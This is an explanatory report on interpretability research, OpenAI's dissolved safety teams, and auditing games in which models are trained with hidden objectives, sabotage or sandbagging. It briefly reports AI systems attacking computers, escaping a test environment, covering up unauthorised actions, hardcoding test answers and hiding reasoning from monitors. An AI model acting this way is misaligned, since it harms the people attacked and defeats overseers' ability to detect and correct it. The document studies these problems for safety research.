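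In the Niskanen Center interview *AI Psychology with Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey compared interpretability as a whole to neuroscience and his group's work to the border between neuroscience and psychology. His group studies topics such as models' personality traits, emotional reactions and situational awareness. Researchers can study these without first identifying every component, much as a psychologist can study memory without a wiring diagram of the brain.

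One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that reading a model's chain of thought, the cheapest way to monitor it, may be becoming less useful. It helps only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Christopher Potts had advised investing in interpretability to prepare for when behavioural tests begin to fail, and Lindsey's team thinks that time may be approaching.

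The team already has a tool, the natural language autoencoder, that can reveal some of what a model's output omits. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's activations represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which does not guarantee that its descriptions are true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

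Lindsey's other main reason is that Anthropic now has real misbehaviour to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey considers it natural to use interpretability to investigate what the model was "thinking" or what in its circumstances drove the decision. In its report on several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The 2027 goal requires exactly this kind of warning, so the incidents are fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not reached it by the autumn of 2026.

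These reasons mostly explain why results have become more valuable, and they don't show that taking models apart was bound to fail. Google DeepMind adopted its new policy after the disappointing experiments. Doubt probably played a part at Anthropic too, since its researchers knew about those experiments and had watched the same methods struggle. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the mood of 2024 and 2025, when teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A feature labelled "God" responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text and sometimes to unrelated text. But a team that still believed in the old agenda could have made the same choice once its colleagues needed help with an incident.

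Economic incentives also favour short-term research. When a company's own model breaks into someone's computer, the company suffers directly, so it captures much of the value of finding out why. It gains less from research that might produce results in 2032. Richard Nelson predicted that firms worried about the near future would undervalue distant discoveries, and an 18-month horizon looks like an example. A more favourable explanation is that very powerful systems may arrive as soon as Amodei expects. A full account of today's models in 2032 could then come too late to help anyone, so even a funder who cared only about safety would shorten the horizon.

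Anthropic's horizon is also much looser than DeepMind's two-week check. DeepMind asks whether a researcher is learning anything, while Anthropic asks when someone could use the result. Neither question shows whether the team's findings are true. In the cybersecurity report, Anthropic's investigators could not identify a single root cause, and if they had, they would have had no known correct answer to check it against. They could change the training they suspected and see whether the behaviour stopped, which is a real test, but only for behaviour that recurs often enough to notice.

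Anthropic doesn't publish the team's budget, so outsiders can't tell whether the money has grown or shrunk.

### Goodfire's case that neurons make sense

The argument for returning to the larger ambition came from someone who had helped persuade the field to give up the simplest version of it. Early researchers hoped to understand networks neuron by neuron, a neuron being a single unit that outputs one number. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and Nick Cammarata, then both at OpenAI, helped popularise superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. This theory, which underlies sparse autoencoders, implies that studying single neurons is hopeless.

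Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the field misread the evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network that researchers studied most in the early years. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. After that, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, neurons in the smallest versions should mix unrelated concepts the most, because those versions have the fewest neurons to spare. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one had separate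 neurons for many kinds of car.

He also went back to the original examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2019 he and Olah found a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the signal there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now finds that no later layer retrieves it. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

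The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. His recent audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, treat each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

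Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mess comes from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a random mixture. Another neuron fired on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on apparent gibberish in web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the gibberish, he found that they were "pr" words too.

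*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, offers some support. It finds that researchers can trace a model's computations through about as few ordinary neurons as sparse autoencoder features. This weakens the case that they must first train a second network, the autoencoder, though it doesn't prove that every neuron has one meaning.

Cammarata's boldest claim is that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He compares the network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go. He suspects that deception consists of many smaller mechanisms that nobody will recognise without looking inside the network. He suggests that this approach might be most of what the field needs, but labels that conclusion "highly speculative".

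### What the critics dispute

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the essay might mark "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an observer who noticed that the strongest praise came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while specialists called the work fine. Ball was more cautious in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he warned that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows.

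thezvi considers the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The models, the tools and the standard for success all changed between the two figures. Some of the increase must come from better tools, which is a real advance but a different one from discovering that networks were clean all along. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on how many weak responses an analyst counts and on what counts as "one thing", and he warns against relying on a single score.

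Even with this concession, his method has a weakness. He often explains a puzzling neuron by looking harder for a theme in its responses, and a clever person can find a theme in almost any collection. His explanation of the "pr" neuron is convincing because the decoded text could have been different. The "V shape" explanation is less convincing, at least until someone uses it to predict which new pictures will activate the neuron. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire's companion post does report automated explanations that predict how neurons behave. The post also reports that deleting the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

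testingthewaters wants to know which texts Goodfire used. People want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody has tried, so a theory that explains familiar text may be of little use. The post suggests trying nonsense, jailbreaks, strings known to make models malfunction, and patterns invented for the occasion that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It proposes a simple standard as well: an explanation of the model's internals should say more about what the model will do than someone could learn by just reading the prompt.

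That standard is demanding, and the headline figures don't show whether it has been met. The 2–4% of neuron poles left unexplained amount to 20,000 to 40,000 in every million, and the behaviour that matters most could depend on them. Goodfire's neurons at least have an advantage over the readable but useless features that the DeepMind researchers had warned about, because they are part of the network itself and perform its computation. But understanding individual neurons doesn't guarantee that researchers can predict how the whole network will behave.

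### Who pays for the larger ambition

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* reports that Menlo Ventures led the round, that Anthropic took part, and that Amodei called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, The Information put Anthropic's share of the round at $1 million and described it as the company's first direct investment in another startup.

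In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (PR Newswire, *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*). B Capital led the round, and the new investors included Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (SVDaily, *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million*, 2026, whose headline understates the sum). Goodfire told investors that it could use interpretability to design better models and to extract discoveries from scientific models. It had already found a new class of possible biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on biological data.

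In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating its models' misbehaviour, one of its senior executives proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, IT之家 reports. The companies made no deal, partly because Goodfire's managers thought selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. In November OpenAI agreed instead to let Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of the findings.

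This money is some evidence that companies can capture part of the value of interpretability research, but not that Cammarata is right, because the investors had paid, and OpenAI had proposed buying Goodfire, before his essay appeared. OpenAI wanted help with incidents, much as Anthropic's safety staff did, and Goodfire meets that demand with work that would fit easily into Lindsey's 18 months. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating for a higher score, and describes simple detectors for it that can run while a model works. Customers who buy such detectors may also end up paying for the search for a complete explanation, but only for as long as Goodfire chooses to fund it. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in telling people that networks are easy to understand.

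### What would settle it

The two companies disagree less than their announcements suggest. Both have moved away from focusing on improving autoencoders, and both build tools to catch misbehaviour now. They differ over whether explaining an entire network should still be a main goal. Lindsey's team has made it a lower priority, while Cammarata thinks it may be within reach, even though they know the same history and made some of it together with the same colleagues.

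A shared measure would have made that harder. In 2023, a low score for readable neurons could mean that neurons were tangled or that the tools for reading them were poor, and nobody could tell which. Most of the field assumed the neurons were tangled, and Cammarata came away pessimistic. If he is right now, researchers spent years working around a problem that mostly didn't exist, and the idea that would have corrected them was in a neglected subsection of a paper he co-wrote in 2021. The early neuron scores may have worked like the poor test in the worked example, which ended some good programmes. Lilly likewise dropped xanomeline, which Karuna later rescued. These two cases suggest keeping a few people on a line of research that most have left, especially when it costs little, as studying the neurons of an open model does. They don't show that most abandoned research deserves another try,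 and the neuron research may still fail.

A better test than the percentage of readable neurons would be to give researchers earlier versions of several models, some of which later misbehaved in ways that pre-release audits missed, without telling them which ones. One group would explain as many neurons as it could and use the explanations to predict what each model would do in unfamiliar situations. Other groups would try to predict the same behavior on the same budget, using linear probes, natural language autoencoders, or only prompts and outputs.

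If the neuron group did no better, readable neurons would seem, like low reconstruction error, to be a good score with no clear use. If it did better, the researchers could repeat the predictions with a tenth of the network explained, then half, then nearly all of it. If accuracy stopped improving after the first tenth, that would favour Anthropic's narrower agenda, because a team could study the parts it needed and ignore the rest. Cammarata's jigsaw argument implies that accuracy should keep rising as more of the network is explained, and perhaps rise fastest towards the end. In that case, Anthropic would have turned away from full explanation just as it was becoming practical.

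## OpenAI's safety teams and the promise of a fifth of its computing power

Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept their interpretability teams but gave them new goals. OpenAI has disbanded three teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI since 2024, and it denies a report that it disbanded a fourth. Of the four, only Superalignment did open-ended alignment research. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem it worked on.

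| Team | Main work | What happened | Its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and closed it in May 2024 | Both leaders resigned, and OpenAI reassigned about 25 others |
| AGI Readiness | Policy research and advice to executives and the board | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 | Its head resigned, and the rest moved to other teams |
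| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI set it up in September 2024 and had closed it by February 2026 | Its leader became "chief futurist", and its seven employees moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause a catastrophe | The Financial Times reported that it closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Its head moved to other work, and nobody appears to have lost a job |

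### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the first of these teams in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling a superintelligent AI. Existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback depend on human judgement, which may fail for a model much smarter than people. So the team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check whether this automated researcher could be trusted, the team would search its behaviour and internals for problems. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether the checks caught them.

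OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called its new Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not promise the team the whole 20%. The pledge was also based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

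The schedule was even less clear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a source familiar with the team said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% in each of the first three and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips, the first schedule would give alignment researchers 20 of them for four years, or 80 chip-years of work. Either of the others would give them about 20 chip-years.

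The team lasted a little over ten months. By then OpenAI would have owed it about 17 chip-years on a generous reading of the promise, 4 if it was providing 5% a year, and 1 if it was leaving most of the computing to the end. If the team had received only 1 chip-year, it could reasonably have felt cheated even though OpenAI could have said it was on schedule.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its computing power came from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but according to these sources, executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were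 anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name after he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

This is good evidence that the team got far less than it expected. It doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company could count work by any of its teams. But OpenAI would be unlikely to close its main research team in the first year if it intended to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth.

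### Why the pledge was hard to enforce

OpenAI made its pledge to the public, not to a contractual partner who could demand the computing power. It set no rule for measuring the pledge and did not commit to publishing any accounts. Staff were therefore the only people likely to notice a shortfall, and they had reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that people leaving the company had to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about this provision, that the company had never used it, and that it was changing the paperwork.

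Staff may still hesitate to speak out. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied retaliating. The researchers dispute the circumstances and warn that the dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns.

OpenAI sensibly promised computing power rather than results, since the results of alignment research are hard to judge. But the Superalignment team had to defend its share of that computing power every three months, probably against colleagues who could point to a product launch or a benchmark score, while the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its biologists five years.

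A milestone would have helped the team argue for its share of computing power. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convinced experts in machine learning and safety. That might be a fair test after four years, but an executive could not have used it in the ninth month to judge whether the team was ahead or behind, or how much refusing another request for computing power would set back the work.

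The team did produce a way of scoring one part of the problem. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers trained the strong model on the weak model's often mistaken answers and calculated

gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) ÷ (*C* − *W*)

where *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the accuracy of the strong model it supervised, and *C* is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If these were 60%, 80% and 90%, the method would recover two thirds of the gap. This is a clear score on a proxy task, but nobody has validated it against the supervision of a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said that the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of computing power.

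Executives may therefore have had trouble judging what the team's research was worth. But OpenAI could have tracked and published the hours of computing power it gave to alignment each quarter without knowing whether any of the research worked, so the immaturity of the science is a poor excuse for leaving the pledge so vague.

### Did immature science end Superalignment?

The best evidence that it did comes from the company's reply to Leike. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (2024), wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence and that empirical understanding could help show the way. They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. Executives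 who think like this will naturally prefer research that gives quick answers.

But Altman and Brockman's reply is weak evidence about why OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. They also promised to continue safety research on different timescales, and they did not say that the team's work had disappointed them. The team was already running experiments on existing models. OpenAI closed it within days of its leaders' resignations, whereas Google DeepMind stopped focusing mainly on sparse autoencoders after an experiment that it published.

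Leike blamed the company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An article in Lawfare argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence doesn't support going that far, because executives who worried about catastrophe might still have thought that chips did more good in testing the next model, or might have given in to the demand for ChatGPT.

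Office politics explains the timing better. In November 2023 Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting chips then got worse, while another said it had been just as bad from the beginning. The sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence inside the company to win arguments over computing power. Depending on which account is right, the team either suffered mainly from losing his support or had never been much of a priority.

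The lack of an accepted measure of progress probably contributed to the team's closure by making the team depend more on one person's standing for protection. Even so, OpenAI could have appointed new leaders and kept the team, and it chose not to.

OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). By August, some of the people who knew how to do that work had left, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, according to Fortune (2024). All three had worked on the weak-supervision experiments. Reassigning a team may therefore end a line of research even if the company keeps most of the staff.

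### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next two teams didn't do alignment research in the usual sense. AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its head was Miles Brundage, whose teams had started OpenAI's programme for having outsiders test its models for dangers and had published research on regulation. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too restrictive for him, that he wanted to be independent of the industry, and that he had done much of what he set out to do. He added that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready, but he welcomed OpenAI's growing investment in safety and encouraged people to work there.

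OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision to resign, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness’ resigns*. The AGI Readiness team's economists moved to the new chief economist's group, and some of its projects went to Mission Alignment. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, after almost three and a half years at OpenAI. In a farewell message, the researcher thanked the company for supporting neglected and slightly odd topics, but could no longer see a place for such work there.

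The Mission Alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, so its name is misleading. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported its end. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by August. Nothing about either team suggests that OpenAI lost patience waiting for a scientific result.

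### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. In July 2026, some of the company's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same month the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president.

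In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its first version of the story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. But Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) points out that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report and that OpenAI does not dispute dividing the work by subject.

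Either way, the episode gives little support to the idea that companies close safety teams because they can't measure progress. If OpenAI is right, it didn't close the team, and if the Financial Times is right, it closed a team whose work was easier to measure than Superalignment's. Evaluators can test whether a model breaks into a computer or gives correct answers about a pathogen. They can't be sure how closely such tests predict real harm, but they can get results without a scientific breakthrough.

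A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company described the reorganisation as streamlining. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the sale could value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion. But a share sale also gives a company a reason to keep its risk assessment in good order, particularly just after its own models have attacked someone, so the sale explains a general wish to simplify better than it explains a decision to weaken this team.

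Leadership changes coincided with all four cases, but the Preparedness team had continued after two earlier heads left. OpenAI moved one of them, Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down to become an intern elsewhere in the company. Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 and left the post within six months.

### Safety work inside product teams

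OpenAI's explanation is that safety belongs with the people who build the models. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This argument has some merit, because safety researchers who work alongside a model's developers see problems sooner and can get them fixed. Google DeepMind's safety team also wants its methods used in production for this reason.

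A team with a launch date may put off any safety work the launch doesn't need. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect effort to move towards whatever the company measures, and a merged team has plenty of product measures. Constantin also warned that no single team now had an overall view of catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain is responsible for maintaining that view.

Some researchers believe AI companies already choose which safety work to support based on what helps their products. In an online discussion, one participant reported that a researcher at OpenAI had said the company strongly favoured safety work that also made its models more capable. This report is second-hand, and others in the discussion were less cynical. One of them rejected the harsher claim that safety teams mostly exist to reassure the public and make models more obedient, calling it fairly false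 of OpenAI and very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This person thought a lot depends on whether a team looks for useful projects that the company won't resist or just follows the incentives. Companies also have an obvious commercial reason to stop their AI from helping a bioterrorist.

Brundage, who had seen these incentives from inside OpenAI for six years, thought they encouraged some safety work. But he considered it irresponsible to assume they would be enough, especially for risks that are new, ambiguous, or very unlikely but very large. If he is right, tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons should survive most reorganisations, because the bad publicity from a failure is easy to foresee. Research on whether a future model might hide its goals would be much less protected.

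### Whether OpenAI has withdrawn

OpenAI still pays for safety work. In addition to the leaders who report to Jain, it now has Scandinaro studying the risks of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. The company also works with Goodfire, studies how well people can monitor its models' written reasoning, and has funded outside alignment researchers through the UK's Alignment Project.

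Most of this deals with models that OpenAI has already built or soon will. The company seems to have withdrawn from a narrower commitment to give a separate team several years to work on a problem that no product has yet. But a list of teams is a poor guide to how much research continues, since a company can close a team and spend more on its subject, or keep the team and give it too few chips. The amount of computing power used would be better evidence. When the four years end in July 2027, OpenAI could publish the total that all its teams have used for superintelligence alignment since July 2023.

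## Auditing games as a way to measure progress

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to train some models to misbehave and see whether its checks caught them. Jan Leike, who had led that team, moved to Anthropic and co-wrote a study that did much the same thing. Auditing games like this one could give alignment researchers the measure of progress they lack, because somebody knows the right answer, but only if skill at finding planted flaws predicts skill at finding real ones.

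### A model that wanted high scores

During a chatbot's training, a second AI called a reward model scores its answers to imitate human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about them could exploit them. Researchers invented 52 such mistakes for the game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

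The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on made-up documents about the 52 biases. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the documents described a fictitious paper from a University of Oxford research group. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it began to exploit the other five as well. The only thing the 52 behaviours had in common was that reward models supposedly liked them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. At first the model readily admitted this aim, so they also trained it to keep the aim secret.

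Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. Only three could search a sample of its training data. After the teams had investigated freely for a time, the organisers showed each team one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

Of the four teams, only the three with training data found the answer. Some investigators chatted with the model or asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some used a prefill attack, writing the start of the model's answers, which sometimes made it reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found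 one for reward-model biases. That feature led them to the planted documents.

Anthropic found the documents equally well with an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence as the query, so that result doesn't show an advantage for interpretability. The autoencoder did better than the search when the researchers started from the chocolate omelette. Searching with the recipe found only more recipes, while the autoencoder showed features for reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features had caused the model to add the chocolate.

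The game had only four teams and one model, too few to rank the methods, and Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from it. The result also depended on a small set of documents that explained the whole flaw, and a real flaw may have no such documents.

### Turning a game into a score

Human investigators can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Building a new game was also slow. By one estimate, the Haiku model took eight to twelve months of one person's work to build, though a second might take only two or three.

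In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which researchers can rerun from scratch as often as they like. A single agent solved the Haiku game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game they tested it on, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Because agents can repeat a game, researchers can measure what a tool adds:

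uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Sam Marks, who led the original study, proposed measuring progress in auditing research by the agents' success rate on standard test models. Auditing researchers would build tools to raise that rate, much as people who design network architectures work to improve a number that nearly all of them accept as a sign of progress. Marks added that the success rate was the right kind of measure but wasn't ready to use, since only one good test model existed at the time and its flaw was artificial.

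*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplied 56 more test models, built from an open model made by Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or with conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigating agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

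The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many different openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to faults they did not have. Tools that read the target's internals helped somewhat on the easiest models but made results slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess.

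Some tools found good evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder displayed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. Uplift therefore measures the tool and its user together. This is reasonable because an auditor needs both, but a score could rise from one year to the next just because the agents had become more capable. To measure progress in the tools, researchers have to keep the agent the same.

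To measure progress, auditing games also have to stay equally difficult. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and accused neither of two harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with models that might be hiding their abilities. Investigators classified one model in five correctly, then two in five when they were allowed more methods. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, whereas the builders of the institute's models were trying to fool the investigators.

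### Finding the motive without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the Haiku game without access to the training data, which had been decisive in the original game. They gave an agent a natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes a model's activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned known reward-model biases.

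Sparse autoencoders, which the fastest human team had used to win the game, did not help this time. In 2025 the researchers had trained them on the target's data, including the planted documents. This time they used only general text, and the sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The earlier success had depended on data that auditors might not have in a real audit.

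The researchers also used earlier work to decide where to apply the new tool. They chose a depth in the network where that work had found signs of reward-model bias, and when they tried a later layer, the tool's output did not mention reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might have picked the wrong layer. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules by grading 22 reports by hand and then applied them to every tool, so the change was probably fair. But the new rules and the use of a different agent make the result hard to compare with the 13% from 2025.

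At a 12% success rate, an auditor would need 24 independent attempts for a 95% chance that at least one was right:

1 − 0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.95

That is affordable when the attempts are automated. But a grader in a game knows the answer and can pick out the three or so correct reports from the 24, while someone in a real audit would have to recognise them without knowing the answer.

### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

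In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's open model Gemma was explaining a short program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

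The researchers collected thousands of such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Claude could read the conversation and use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three tools had succeeded in auditing games, but Claude predicted no better with any of them than by reading the conversation alone.

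Karvonen and his colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, the word may show up in its activations even when nothing in the conversation explains it. The cause of a natural mistake, however, is usually in the prompt. The tools picked up the input names and the mistake, but rarely indicated that one had caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

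This result deserves weight because three of the four researchers had helped build the natural language autoencoder and the fourth had led the work on activation oracles. But predicting the effect of an edit differs from finding a hidden motive, and the study chose behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain. Interpretability tools may still help when no such edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion influenced a model. The study is stronger evidence against assuming that success in auditing games carries over to other tasks than it is against the tools.

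How researchers plant a flaw also affects the score. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often, but the same tools still found a given quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, which is probably closer to how real flaws arise. They were generally even harder to find in a second model that had learned them by imitating the first.

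A badly planted flaw can also make an auditing tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had rewarded bare yes-or-no answers, and some of the models could no longer explain their decisions. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens, a simple interpretability tool, tended to improve at revealing the rule. When an auditor fails to find a planted flaw, the cause may therefore be a bad tool or a damaged model.

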